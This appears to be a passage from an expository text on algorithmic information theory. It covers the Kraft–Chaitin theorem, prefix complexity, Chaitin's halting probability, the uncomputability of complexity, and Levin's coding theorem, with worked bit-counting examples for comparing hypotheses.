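In algorithmic information theory, however, the list usually comes from a computation that is still running. The computation produces requests for codewords one at a time, in no particular order, and we can't take back a codeword once we have assigned it. A careless assignment can therefore block later requests. Suppose the first two requests are for three digits each, and we assign 000 and 100. If the third request is for a single digit, the three weights add up to only $\tfrac18 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$, but we can't meet the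 request because 0 and 1 each begin a codeword already in use.

The *Kraft–Chaitin theorem* states that an algorithm can meet every request as it arrives, as long as the weights never add up to more than 1. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) credits Levin, Claus-Peter Schnorr and Chaitin with finding this independently. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, proves it by treating it as a problem of allocating computer memory.

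The algorithm keeps a list of free intervals, each corresponding to a bit string, and no two of them have the same width. At first the list contains only the interval from 0 to 1. When a request arrives for a codeword of width $w = 2^{-\ell}$, the algorithm takes the narrowest free interval that is at least $w$ wide. If the interval is exactly $w$ wide, the algorithm assigns its string to the request. If the interval is wider, the algorithm cuts it into pieces of width $w, w, 2w, 4w$ and so on, up to half the original width. It then assigns the leftmost piece's string to the request and returns the other pieces to the list.

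After a cut, the free intervals still have different widths. The algorithm chose the narrowest free interval that was wide enough, so no other free interval had a width between $w$ and the width of the chosen one. The returned pieces all have widths in this range, and each has a different width.

Suppose that a request fails because every free interval is narrower than $w$. Their widths are then distinct terms of the series $w/2, w/4, w/8, \dots$, and there are finitely many of them, so the total free space is less than $w$. Adding this request would therefore bring the sum of the weights above 1, which the theorem rules out.

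*Every Computably Enumerable Random Real Is Provably Computably Enumerable Random* (2008) formalises this algorithm and its proof of correctness, and gives an example with requests for two, four and three digits. Adding a fourth request for a single digit gives this sequence:

| Digits requested | Codeword assigned | Strings whose intervals are still free |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 00 | 01, 1 |
| 4 | 0100 | 0101, 011, 1 |
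| 3 | 011 | 0101, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0101 |

The theorem lets us turn weights back into programs. Suppose a computation lists objects with a requested length for each, and the total weight of these lengths is at most 1. Each object then has a self-delimiting program of the requested length plus a constant. The constant is the length of a program that reruns the computation, repeats the codeword assignments and outputs the object whose codeword it has read. This step is also central to the coding theorem, which relates the length of the shortest program for a string to the total weight of all its programs.

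### Prefix complexity

A prefix-free machine reads its program one bit at a time and can't go back. Nothing marks the end of the program. Gács (2021) explains in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* that such a machine must determine from the bits themselves how many to read. If it halts after reading exactly the string $p$, then $p$ is a program. Given a longer input that begins with $p$, the machine would halt at the same place, before reading the remaining bits, so the longer string is not a program.

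Expressions in Tromp's binary lambda calculus are already self-delimiting. One expression follows a λ, two follow an application marker, and a variable ends at its first zero. A reader can therefore tell at the last digit of 0010, the code for λ1, that the expression is complete.

A universal machine of this kind can read a self-delimiting number $i$ and then imitate the $i$-th prefix-free machine on the bits that follow. Shen instead constructs one from ordinary programs. No algorithm can decide whether the inputs on which an ordinary program halts form a prefix-free set, so his machine runs the program on all inputs in parallel. When the program halts on an input, the machine discards that input if it is a prefix or an extension of one on which the program halted earlier. This makes every program prefix-free and does not change programs that were already prefix-free.

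From here on, $U$ is a prefix-free universal machine. The *prefix complexity* of a string is

$$K(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

Levin and Gács introduced prefix complexity $K$ in 1974 and Chaitin in 1975, according to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010). The invariance theorem holds for $K$ with the same proof as for plain complexity $C$.

We can take the lengths in the ring example to be lengths on such a machine. The ring program never halts, since it outputs a bit at every tick, but $U$ reads only its 70 bits. The strings that $U$ reads in full without reading further also form a prefix-free set, so the Kraft inequality also applies to non-halting programs like this one.

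The two complexities are never far apart:

$$C(x) \le K(x) + c, \qquad K(x) \le C(x) + 2\log_2 C(x) + c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The first bound holds because a plain universal machine can imitate a prefix-free one. For the second, take a shortest plain program and put its length in front, written in a self-delimiting code. A plain program of 1,000 bits becomes a self-delimiting one of 1,016 bits plus a constant if the delta code supplies the length.

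A plain machine can print an $n$-bit string digit by digit from a program of about $n$ bits, but a program for a prefix-free machine must also specify where the string ends, so the bound becomes $K(x) \le n + K(n) + c$. Shen shows that one can't simply drop the $K(n)$ term. If every string $x$ of every length $n$ had $K(x) \le n + c$, the strings of each length would contribute at least $2^{-c}$ to the sum of $2^{-K(x)}$, and the sum would diverge.

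$K$ also differs from $C$ by more than a correction for length. *Complexity of complexity and strings with maximal plain and prefix Kolmogorov complexity* (2012) gives a short proof of Robert Solovay's 1975 result that infinitely many strings have nearly the greatest possible plain complexity for their length but fall short of the greatest possible prefix complexity. The shortfall grows without limit as the length $n$ increases, but only about as fast as $\log_2\log_2 n$, which is about 4 when $n$ is a million.

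### The halting probability Ω

Adding up the weights of all the programs that halt gives

$$\Omega = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ halts}} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Ω, also known as Chaitin's constant, is the probability that $U$ eventually halts if a coin toss supplies each bit it reads. The Kraft inequality implies that Ω is at most 1. On a toy machine that halts on 0, 10 and 110 but runs forever after reading 111, this probability would be $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 = \tfrac78$. It is also less than 1 on a universal machine, because some programs run forever.

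One can approximate Ω from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ halts. The running total approaches Ω, but one can never tell from it how much is still missing. Anyone who knew the first $n$ binary digits of Ω could work out which programs of up to $n$ bits halt. Suppose Ω begins 0.110 in binary, so that it lies between 3/4 and 7/8. Once the running total reaches 3/4, no other program of three bits or fewer can halt, because it would add at least 1/8 and take the total to 7/8 or more. Since no algorithm can decide in general whether programs halt, no algorithm can compute the digits of Ω.

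Knowing those digits would settle many mathematical questions. Bédard gives the example of a program that tests even numbers in turn and halts if it finds one greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is true exactly when this program runs forever, and the first few thousand digits of Ω would be enough to determine whether it does.

The weights of halting programs add up to Ω, not 1. Dividing each weight by Ω would correct this, but no one can calculate the corrected values exactly. The correction would not change the odds between any two programs.

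### Programs built from parts

A hypothesis about a sensor usually has at least two parts, one that generates a world and one that reads the sensor's stream out of it. We would like its length to be the sum of the lengths of its parts. With self-delimiting programs, this works up to a constant:

$$K(x,y) \le K(x) + K(y) + c,$$

where $K(x,y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs both strings as a pair. To see why, write a shortest program for $x$ and then a shortest program for $y$. The first program ends itself, so the machine knows where the second begins. The constant pays for an instruction to run two programs in succession and pair their outputs.

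Plain programs don't join up in this way, because the machine can't tell where the first one stops. It needs the length of one of them as well, which gives

$$C(x,y) \le C(x) + C(y) + 2\log_2 C(x) + c.$$

Better encodings shrink the extra term, but Gács shows by a counting argument that a logarithmic term must remain. Suppose two strings have lengths that add up to 1,023. The first string can have any length from 0 to 1,023, and each of these 1,024 choices allows $2^{1{,}023}$ pairs, so there are $2^{1{,}033}$ pairs. There are fewer than $2^{1{,}033}$ programs shorter than 1,033 bits, so at least one pair needs a program of 1,033 bits or more. Described separately, the two strings in that pair need at most 1,023 bits in total, plus constants. The ten additional bits specify where the first string ends. This number grows as the strings get longer, so no constant can cover it.

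To find the sensor's address in the ring hypothesis, a plain machine would need the length of the world program, which is 60 bits. The number 60 takes 11 bits in the gamma code, so the hypothesis would take 81 bits instead of 70, and its weight would fall by a factor of 2,048. A hypothesis made of ten 60-bit parts would need nine such numbers, or 99 more bits, while a rival written as a single piece would need none. Plain lengths would therefore penalize a hypothesis for being divided into parts. Self-delimiting programs avoid this, but each part's length already includes the bits used to mark its end.

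The sum $K(x) + K(y)$ is only an upper bound, because the two strings may have something in common. To make it exact, let $K(y \mid z)$ be the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs $y$ when the machine also has $z$ available at no cost. Let $x^*$ be a shortest program for $x$. The *chain rule* is

$$K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y \mid x^*) + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for an error that never exceeds some constant. One direction follows from joining programs as before, except that the second program can now use $x^*$. For the other direction, one has to show that no program for the pair is much shorter than this, and Bédard's proof relies on the coding theorem.

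The rule conditions on $x^*$ rather than $x$ because $x^*$ contains slightly more information. Its length is $K(x)$, which no algorithm can compute from $x$ in general. Suppose $y$ is the number $K(x)$. Running $x^*$ gives $x$, and measuring its length gives $y$, so the shortest program for the pair is only a constant longer than the shortest program for $x$ alone. But *Relating and contrasting plain and prefix Kolmogorov complexity* (2013) cites a result by Gács that, at every length, there are strings $x$ for which $K(K(x) \mid x)$ is close to the logarithm of their length. If we conditioned on $x$ alone, the formula would overestimate the length of the pair's shortest program by nearly that amount, or on the order of 20 bits for a string of a million bits. Conditioning on both $x$ and $K(x)$ works as well as conditioning on $x^*$, because the machine can run all programs of length $K(x)$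 in parallel until one outputs $x$.

The shortest program for the pair $(x,y)$ is as long as the shortest program for $(y,x)$, up to a constant. Describing the two strings together instead of separately saves $K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y)$ bits, and this saving measures the information they share.

### Common errors in counting bits

The bits that mark where a program's data ends are easy to forget. Suppose a program prints an 80-bit record and halts, using 20 bits for the printing instruction and 80 for the record. It must also encode the record's length, which takes 11 bits in the delta code, so the full program is 111 bits long. Leaving out those 11 bits would give it 2,048 times too much weight. A program for the coin hypothesis can copy digits forever, and we ask only whether its output begins with the record. It should have no end marker, so its correct length is 100 bits.

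Another mistake is to count a shared subroutine twice. Suppose the sensor moves one cell around the ring at each tick. Both the world program and the extraction program then need a routine that goes from the last cell back to the first. Suppose also that the programs take 60 and 30 bits when written separately, including 15 bits in each for the routine. If a 3-bit call lets the extraction program use the world program's copy, it shrinks to 18 bits. The hypothesis then takes 78 bits instead of 90, which makes its weight 4,096 times as great. The chain rule avoids the double count because it adds only the bits that the second program needs once the first is given, including those for the call.

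People also make the mistake of counting bits for an unbounded number as if its range were known. Suppose the extraction program has to specify that the sensor starts at tick 1,000, and the world's clock has no last tick. The number takes 16 bits in the delta code. Counting only its ten binary digits leaves out the information about how many digits to read, and gives the hypothesis 64 times too much weight. Specifying a limit first takes bits too. It takes 7 bits in the gamma code to specify that ten digits follow, which brings the total to 17. Ten bits is correct for the sensor's cell, because the world program's 60 bits already include the size of the ring.

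## Bounding the length of the shortest program

We stipulated a 70-bit program for the ring hypothesis, but when someone writes a program to explain a real record, a shorter one with the same output may exist. Upper bounds on $K(x)$, the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for a record $x$, are easy to find and check, but lower bounds for a particular record are almost never available.

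### Upper bounds from working programs

A 500-bit program that outputs $x$ and halts proves that $K(x)$ is at most 500. Anyone can check this by running the program, without knowing how the author found it.

The ring program gives an upper bound for the first million bits of its stream. It never halts, so we add an instruction to stop after a million bits. Writing the number one million takes 28 bits in the delta code, which brings the total to 98 bits plus a constant for the instruction. For any other million-bit record, a program that prints the digits gives an upper bound of about 1,000,028 bits plus a constant.

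### Counting the short programs

There are $1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{n-c-1} = 2^{n-c} - 1$ bit strings with fewer than $n-c$ digits. Each of them is a program for at most one string, and there are $2^n$ strings of length $n$. Fewer than one $n$-bit string in $2^c$ therefore has a program more than $c$ bits shorter than itself:

$$\frac{\#\{x \text{ of length } n : K(x) < n - c\}}{2^n} < 2^{-c}.$$

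Shen points out that $c = 7$ already makes the proportion less than 1%. With $c = 30$ it is less than one in a billion. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) adds that the bound still holds if the machine can consult some fixed string whose length isn't counted in the program's length, so even access to a library of physics textbooks would not help to compress most strings.

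Shen considers a program advertised as compressing every sufficiently long file to at most 90% of its size. Such a program cannot exist, because there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ files of a million bits but fewer than $2^{900{,}001}$ strings of 900,000 bits or less. Many files would have to share a compressed version, and the decompressor could restore only one file from each version.

A similar bound applies to hypotheses other than the fair coin. Let $P$ be a hypothesis that gives each $n$-bit record $x$ the probability $P(x)$. If $K(x)$ is more than $c$ bits below $-\log_2 P(x)$, then $P(x) < 2^{-c} \times 2^{-K(x)}$. By the Kraft inequality, the weights $2^{-K(x)}$ add up to at most 1, so under $P$ all such records together have probability less than $2^{-c}$. If $P$ really produced the record, even an exhaustive search is very unlikely to find a program much shorter than $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits.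 *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* gives a simple exception, in which a fair coin lands on 1 a million times in a row and produces a string that a short program can print.

The counting argument gives statistical lower bounds, which depend on knowing where the record came from. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have no short program. But an observer with a million bits from a camera does not know what produced them, so can't infer from the counting argument that this record is one of the many incompressible strings.

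### Why no program can compute complexity

The proof that $K(x)$ is not computable adapts Berry's paradox, which Bédard states in terms of syllables. English has finitely many descriptions of twenty syllables or less, so some whole numbers have no such description, and one of them is the smallest. But the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" describes that number in nineteen syllables.

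In English, one can blame the contradiction on the vagueness of "described". Replacing descriptions with programs removes that vagueness and gives us a proof. Suppose that a 10,000-bit program could compute $K(x)$ for any string $x$. A second program could then go through all strings in order, use the first program to compute the complexity of each, and halt at the first string with a complexity above 1,000,000. Such a string exists because only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer. If the search takes 1,000 bits and the number 1,000,000 takes 28, the second program has 11,028 bits, yet it outputs a string that supposedly has no program of a million bits or fewer.

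This is a contradiction, so the 10,000-bit program can't exist. A longer one can't exist either, because we can raise the target. Writing a target $m$ takes only slightly more than $\log_2 m$ bits, so a large enough target exceeds the length of the program that searches for it.

The proof only requires that the first program never returns a value above $K(x)$. It therefore also rules out a program that returns only a lower bound on $K(x)$, if that bound is sometimes large. Shen proves that every computable lower bound stays below some fixed number. For a 10,000-bit program and the same 1,000-bit search, this number is about 11,000, even though most million-bit strings have a complexity near a million.

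Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, shows that no program can correctly compute the plain complexity of infinitely many strings, even if it gives no answer on the rest. Individual values can still be known. For example, researchers have worked out the longest time that any Turing machine with fewer than five states runs before halting. Any of these machines that is still running after that time will never halt.

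### Approaching the shortest length from above

Although no program computes $K(x)$, a program can approach it from above. It starts with the length of a program that contains $x$ and prints it, which is an upper bound on $K(x)$. It then runs every program up to that length in parallel. After $t$ steps of each, its estimate $K_t(x)$ is the length of the shortest one that has output $x$ and halted, or the initial bound if none has.

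As $t$ increases, $K_t(x)$ can fall but never rise. It eventually equals $K(x)$, because the shortest program for $x$ halts after a finite number of steps. But no algorithm can determine in general when this has happened. A shorter program may still be running, and it may or may not eventually halt with output $x$. If we could always recognise the final value, we could compute $K(x)$, which is uncomputable.

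Nor is there a number of steps that suffices for every string. Vitányi notes that for any $t$, the estimate after $t$ steps is still too high for infinitely many strings. The search is also hopelessly slow. At a billion programs per second, it would take about 37,000 years just to try all the bit strings of length 70, the length of the ring program. (Limiting the running time gives a computable quantity, which can be larger than $K(x)$.)

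Vitányi reports that, given an $n$-bit string $x$, an algorithm can still compute a list of on the order of $n^2$ candidates that is guaranteed to include a program for $x$ whose length is within a constant of the shortest. For a million-bit record, that is roughly a trillion candidates instead of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. $K(x)$ remains uncomputable, since some of the candidates may run forever and no algorithm can always identify which ones.

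### Chaitin's limit on proofs

Chaitin's incompleteness theorem limits the lower bounds that a formal theory can prove, even for a single record. A formal theory here is a set of axioms and rules of inference from which a program can list all the theorems. For every such theory $T$ that proves only true statements, there is a number $c_T$ such that $T$ proves no statement of the form "$K(x) > m$" with $m$ greater than $c_T$.

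The proof is another version of Berry's paradox. A program can generate theorems until it finds one of the form "$K(x) > m$", and then output $x$. The program needs a description of the theory, instructions for the search and the number $m$. If $m$ is greater than the program's length, finding such a theorem would mean that a program shorter than $m$ outputs $x$. The theorem would then be false, so the theory doesn't prove it.

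In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin wrote out such a program for a machine he had designed. With an $N$-bit formal theory, one can't exhibit any specific object with a complexity above $N + 2{,}359$ bits on that machine. Shen roughly estimates that $c_T$ is at most 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and machine. If someone tosses a coin a million times, the resulting string has complexity above 100,000 with overwhelming probability, but neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove this about the string.

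According to *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016), the theory only has to be consistent and contain basic arithmetic, even if some of the statements it proves are false. If it proved a false statement of the form "$K(x) > m$", some program of at most $m$ bits would output $x$, and the theory could verify that program's run step by step and contradict its own theorem. An algorithm can calculate a suitable $c_T$ from the theory, but no algorithm can use $c_T$ to produce a string whose complexity exceeds it. Tossing a coin enough times will almost certainly produce such a string, but the theory can't prove that the string's complexity exceeds $c_T$.

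$c_T$ depends on the machine as well as the theory, so it doesn't measure the theory's strength alone. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) bases its version of the proof on the limited information content of any axiom system with a finite description, but a construction like Müller's $U_{\text{bad}}$ can bring $c_T$ down to one. Let a machine $V$ treat any program that begins with 1 as a program for $U$. Given the single digit 0 as its program, $V$ searches the theory's theorems for a statement that some string has complexity above 1 on $V$, and outputs that string. If the theory proved such a statement, the one-digit program would output the string and make the statement false. A consistent theory with basic arithmetic therefore can't prove that any string has a complexity above one bit on $V$, however strong its axioms are.

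### Compressors and the digits of π

In practice, people often get an upper bound from a compressor such as zip. The bound has to include the decompressor:

$$K(x) \le \ell(\text{compressed file}) + \ell(\text{decompressor}) + \text{constant},$$

where both parts are self-delimiting. Shen compares this to a self-extracting archive, a file that contains its own decompression program in case the recipient doesn't have one. Without the decompressor's length, the figure is meaningless, because the decompressor could have the whole record stored inside it, as $U_{\text{bad}}$ does. The decompressor's length cancels when two hypotheses both use it, but not when only one does.

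A compressor finds only the kinds of regularity it was designed to find, typically repeated phrases and symbols that occur more often than others. Vitányi says that he and Rudi Cilibrasi, who used compressors to estimate complexity, assumed that natural data contain no complicated mathematical constructs such as π. If a good compressor can find the main regularities in the data, its output is not much longer than the shortest program.

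Hutter uses π to compare a deterministic hypothesis with coin tosses, and the example also shows what happens when this assumption is false. The first 28 binary digits of π are

1100100100001111110110101010

Hutter's paper has a 0 instead of a 1 at digit 27. That single misprint would refute the π hypothesis, unless its program also specified which digit to change. Suppose a program to calculate π takes 500 bits on $U$. As in the ring example, the coin hypothesis takes fewer bits at first, but the two are equal after 480 digits. After a million digits, the π hypothesis still takes 500 bits and the coin hypothesis takes 1,000,020.

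An ordinary compressor would store those million digits almost verbatim, because they pass the usual statistical tests for randomness and contain no more repetition than coin tosses would. Its estimate would be too high by nearly a million bits. The ring's stream would probably cause the same problem, since Rule 30 produces irregular columns from a very short program. An observer who relied on an ordinary compressor could therefore keep believing the coin hypothesis indefinitely. If a compressor shortens a record by a lot, the record has a regularity, but if it doesn't, the record may be random or have a regularity the compressor can't find.

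### Comparing two written lengths

The lengths people write down for two rival hypotheses are upper bounds. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the total costs of hypotheses $A$ and $B$ as written, including their data costs. Each program may be longer than the shortest one that makes the same predictions, and we can call the excess its *slack*, $s_A$ or $s_B$. The true lead of $A$ over $B$ is

$$(L_B - s_B) - (L_A - s_A) \;\ge\; (L_B - L_A) - s_B.$$

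If $A$'s program is the shorter one as written, shortening it further would only increase $A$'s lead. $A$ stays ahead if its lead exceeds the amount by which the losing program could be shortened. No algorithm can compute that amount in general, and Chaitin's theorem limits how far anyone can prove it to be small.

In *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, Adriaans and Vitányi prove a related result about the minimum description length (MDL) method, which chooses the hypothesis that minimizes the total length of its program and the data encoded with its help. They consider a search that replaces its current hypothesis whenever it finds one with a lower total. The new hypothesis is guaranteed to fit the data better if the total falls by more than the old program's slack plus a margin that grows logarithmically with the size of the data. If the total falls by less, the new hypothesis may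 fit worse. They compare this to a jigsaw puzzle, where sorting the pieces by shape at the start creates order but brings the solution no closer.

Sometimes we can bound the slack. The coin hypothesis has a 20-bit program, so its slack can't exceed 20 bits, and encoding the data always takes one bit per recorded bit. After 80 recorded bits, its total length is at least 80 bits, however much the program is shortened. The ring hypothesis has a total length of at most 70 bits, so it keeps at least 10 bits of its 30-bit lead.

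There is no such help when both programs are long. If Hutter's program for known physics can shrink to a tenth of its size, as he guessed, it could be about 144,000 bits shorter. He thinks a program based on string theory would be about as long, and that finding out which theory is simpler would take a major but worthwhile effort. Until someone makes that effort, even a 100,000-bit difference between the written programs would be weak evidence.

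Small choices in writing a program can also greatly change a hypothesis's weight. Chaitin wrote several versions of a search for LISP expressions that a formal theory proves to be as short as possible for their value. The search adds 410 characters to the length of the theory in the course version of *The Limits of Mathematics* and 419 in the tutorial version. At eight bits per character, the difference is 72 bits, which would change the weight by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

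### Equalising the effort

We can't measure the slack, so we have to make it likely that the two programs have similar amounts of it. We first fix the language, the permitted libraries and the record that both programs have to account for, because different codes favour different hypotheses, as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* warns.

Two teams of similar skill then get the same number of hours and the same computing time to shorten the programs. Halfway through, they exchange programs. They score a point for every bit they remove from either one, so neither team gains by leaving a rival's program long. If someone finds a trick that shortens one program, such as a more compact way to write a loop, the teams also try it on the other. They keep a log of the lengths, which might look like this for two invented hypotheses that both match the record exactly:

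| Hours spent on each program | Length of $A$ | Length of $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 700 |
| 10 | 610 | 655 |
| 20 | 560 | 640 |
| 40 | 548 | 634 |
| 80 | 545 | 633 |

$B$'s first draft was 200 bits shorter than $A$'s, apparently because $B$'s author had already worked on it. After 80 hours, $A$'s program is 88 bits shorter than $B$'s. The last 40 hours removed only one bit from $B$'s program, so more work of the same kind is unlikely to close the gap. A new idea still could. For example, someone might spend 80 hours tuning a compressor on the digits of π, then recognise them and write a much shorter program. The log is therefore evidence, but not proof, that $A$ has the shorter program.

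When there is no log, unequal effort is often visible in the programs themselves. One may be tightly packed while the other still has descriptive variable names and checks for errors that never occur. One may use a built-in command that the language's designer added with its hypothesis in mind. Numerical constants are also often stored with more precision than they need. Hutter notes that in smooth models with $n$ observations, a parameter needs only about $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$ bits of precision, plus a constant. For a million observations that is about 10 bits, so a program that stores 20 parameters at 64 bits each could be over 1,000 bits too long.

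It is also a bad sign if an outsider can remove a large part of the lead in one afternoon, or if the author kept shortening the favoured program until it was ahead and then stopped.

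## From the shortest program to total probability: the coding theorem

So far we have weighed an output by a single program, the shortest one available. Every output has other programs too. For example, one program for the ring might update the cells from left to right, and another from right to left. Someone who supplies the machine's input by tossing a coin could hit on any of them, so the chance of getting a string $x$ is the sum of all their weights:

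$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

This is the *algorithmic probability* of $x$. The sum of $m(x)$ over all strings is the halting probability Ω, which is less than 1. This makes $m$ a *semimeasure*, an assignment of probabilities whose total may be less than 1.

Prefix complexity $K(x)$ depends only on the shortest program, so it could be misleading if a string has many longer ones. A string with a thousand 80-bit programs and none shorter would have a probability of about $1{,}000 \times 2^{-80} \approx 2^{-70.03}$, nearly the same as a string with a single 70-bit program. Judged by their shortest programs, the first string would seem 1,024 times less probable than the second.

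Some of the extra programs are trivial. Suppose a 10-bit instruction makes $U$ read a number $k$ in the delta code, skip the next $k$ digits and run whatever follows. Every program for $x$ then has $2^k$ padded versions for each $k$. The skipped digits divide each version's weight by $2^k$, which cancels the number of versions, so only the bits for the instruction and for $k$ reduce their total weight. The delta code's codeword weights add up to 1, so all the padded versions together weigh 1/1,024 as much as the original program. Programs that use different methods are harder to deal with, because nobody can list all the methods in advance.

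### The coding theorem

Levin proved that long programs can outweigh the shortest one by at most a constant factor. According to his *coding theorem*, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$-\log_2 m(x) \;\le\; K(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 m(x) + c.$$

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* also points to independent work by Chaitin, who gave some of the credit to N. Pippenger.

The first inequality is easy. The shortest program for $x$ is one term of the sum, so $m(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(x)}$.

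For the second, we have to show that a string with a large total weight has a short program, even if every program we know for it is long. The probabilities $m(x)$ add up to at most 1, so at most $2^{71}$ strings can have a probability of $2^{-71}$ or more. The string with a thousand 80-bit programs is one of them. A program can list these strings as it finds them, by running all programs in parallel and adding up the weights of those that have halted. Our string's position in the list fits in 71 bits. The program must also contain the threshold, and writing 71 takes 11 bits in the delta code, so its length is 82 bits plus a constant for the listing procedure.

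Those 11 bits would grow with the threshold, so they can't be part of a constant. The full proof avoids them by using the Kraft–Chaitin theorem. Under this theorem, an algorithm can assign prefix-free codewords to requests as they arrive, as long as the requested weights never add up to more than 1.

Let $m_t(x)$ be the total weight of the programs of up to $t$ bits that have output $x$ and halted within $t$ steps. This estimate never falls as $t$ increases, and it approaches $m(x)$. Like Ω, $m$ is *lower semicomputable*: a program can approximate it from below, but nobody can tell how close the approximation is. Whenever the estimate for $x$ first reaches some power $2^{-k}$, we request a codeword of $k+1$ digits for $x$. If it reaches several powers in one step, we request a codeword only for the largest.

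The string with a thousand 80-bit programs produces these requests, if the computation finds the programs one at a time:

| Programs found | Estimate of $m(x)$ | Digits requested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2^{-80}$ | 81 |
| 2 | $2^{-79}$ | 80 |
| 4 | $2^{-78}$ | 79 |
| … | … | … |
| 512 | $2^{-71}$ | 72 |

The thousandth program leaves the estimate just short of $2^{-70}$, so 72 digits is the shortest request.

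We still have to check that the requests fit. Let $2^{-k}$ be the largest power that the estimate for $x$ ever reaches. The requests for $x$ all have different lengths, and the shortest has $k+1$ digits, so their weights add up to at most

$$2^{-(k+1)} + 2^{-(k+2)} + 2^{-(k+3)} + \cdots = 2^{-k} \le m(x).$$

Over all strings, the requests therefore add up to at most Ω, which is less than 1, so by the Kraft–Chaitin theorem every request gets its codeword.

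Finally, we build a decoder, a prefix-free machine $D$ that reruns this whole computation and repeats the assignments. It reads digits until they form an assigned codeword, then outputs the string that the codeword belongs to and halts. It doesn't matter that $D$ can never tell whether a shorter codeword for $x$ will turn up later, because the old ones stay valid. Let $r_D$ be the string that makes $U$ imitate $D$. Then $r_D$ followed by the codeword is a program for $x$ on $U$, and its length is $\ell(r_D) + k + 1$. Since the estimate never reached $2^{-(k-1)}$, we have $m(x) \le 2^{-(k-1)}$, so $k + 1 \le -\log_2 m(x) + 2$. This gives

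$$K(x) \le -\log_2 m(x) + 2 + \ell(r_D),$$

which proves the theorem with $c = 2 + \ell(r_D)$. Shen rounds the estimates up to powers of two instead, and also ends up with 2 plus a constant for the decoder.

In general, $2^k$ programs of length $n$ with the same output $x$ have a total weight of $2^{-(n-k)}$, so $x$ also has a program of at most $n - k + c$ bits. That program runs every other program and records the results, so it gives no insight into $x$ and would take an extremely long time to run.

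### Reasoning with the shortest program alone

By the coding theorem, the shortest program for $x$ contributes at least a fraction $2^{-c}$ of $m(x)$, where $c$ is the same for every string. No string can have more than $2^c$ shortest programs, because their total weight would exceed $m(x)$.

We can therefore use the shortest programs for two strings to compare their total probabilities, with a bounded error. If $K(y)$ exceeds $K(x)$ by $L$ bits, then $x$ is between $2^{L-c}$ and $2^{L+c}$ times as probable as $y$ when we count all programs. If $L$ is greater than $c$, $x$ is more probable than $y$ no matter how many longer programs produce $y$.

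The theorem also connects program length to hypotheses that assign probabilities. Shen defines $m$ without mentioning program length. He lists all the machines that can toss coins while they run, each of which produces its outputs with certain probabilities. He then builds another machine that picks number $i$ with some positive probability $p_i$ and imitates machine $i$. The new machine outputs any string $x$ with probability at least $p_i$ times the probability that machine $i$ outputs $x$. Its output distribution, $m$, therefore has *dominance*, meaning that it is at least a fixed positive fraction of every other distribution in the class. Shen's $m$ and the sum over programs differ by at most a constant factor.

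Combining dominance with the coding theorem gives an upper bound on complexity from any computable hypothesis $\mu$ that assigns probabilities to finite strings:

$$K(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + c_\mu.$$

The constant $c_\mu$ depends on the hypothesis but not on the string. Shen applies this to a biased coin. If at least 90% of the digits in an $n$-digit string are ones, then

$$K(x) \le 0.469\,n + 2\log_2 n + \text{constant}.$$

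The second term covers the bits that encode the string's length. For a million digits, the bound is about 469,036 bits plus the constant. We can therefore turn any computable hypothesis about finite strings into a program that outputs the record, as we did with the coin-flip hypothesis. Up to a constant, the program's length includes the bits needed to encode the data under that hypothesis.

The chain rule also looks more familiar in terms of $m$. Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin (2017), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness*, rewrite it as

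$$m(y \mid x, K(x)) \approx \frac{m(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} m(x,y')},$$

where ≈ allows a constant factor. This is the ordinary formula for the probability of $y$ given $x$. They also show why $K(x)$ has to appear as a condition. The denominator is about $m(x)$, which we can only approximate from below. As the estimate of $m(x)$ rises, the fraction falls, so we can't approximate the fraction from below and the argument from dominance fails. If we know $K(x)$, we can use $2^{-K(x)}$ as the denominator, and it stays put.

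*Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* (Day, 2009) mentions a suggestion that the coding theorem ties Bayes' theorem to Occam's razor. Shen's construction lends this some support. The probabilities $p_i$ can be any positive computable values and don't have to decrease with length, yet the mixture still gives each string a probability within a constant factor of $2^{-K(x)}$. So the averaging produces a preference for strings with short programs even if the $p_i$ weren't chosen to favor them. But the constant depends on the $p_i$, so choosing them raises the same problem as choosing a machine.

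### Differences smaller than the constant

The theorem gives no information about differences smaller than $c$, and $c$ includes the length of the decoder. If the decoder takes 500 bits on $U$, the theorem only guarantees that the string with a thousand 80-bit programs has a program of at most 572 bits, and we already know it has programs of 80 bits. The guarantee becomes useful only when a string has more than about $2^{500}$ programs of the same length.

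The size of the constant depends on the machine. Let $V$ be a machine that ignores the first 20 digits of its input and runs the rest as a program for $U$. Each program for $U$ turns into $2^{20}$ programs for $V$, each 20 bits longer, so $m(x)$ is the same on both machines but $K(x)$ is 20 bits greater on $V$. A shortest program on $V$ contributes at most about a millionth of the total weight. This doesn't affect a comparison of two strings on $V$, because both complexities increase by 20 bits. It would bias the comparison if the machine ignored 20 digits only in programs that simulate cellular automata. The ring hypothesis would then be penalized by 20 bits if we counted only one of its programs, but not if we counted them all.

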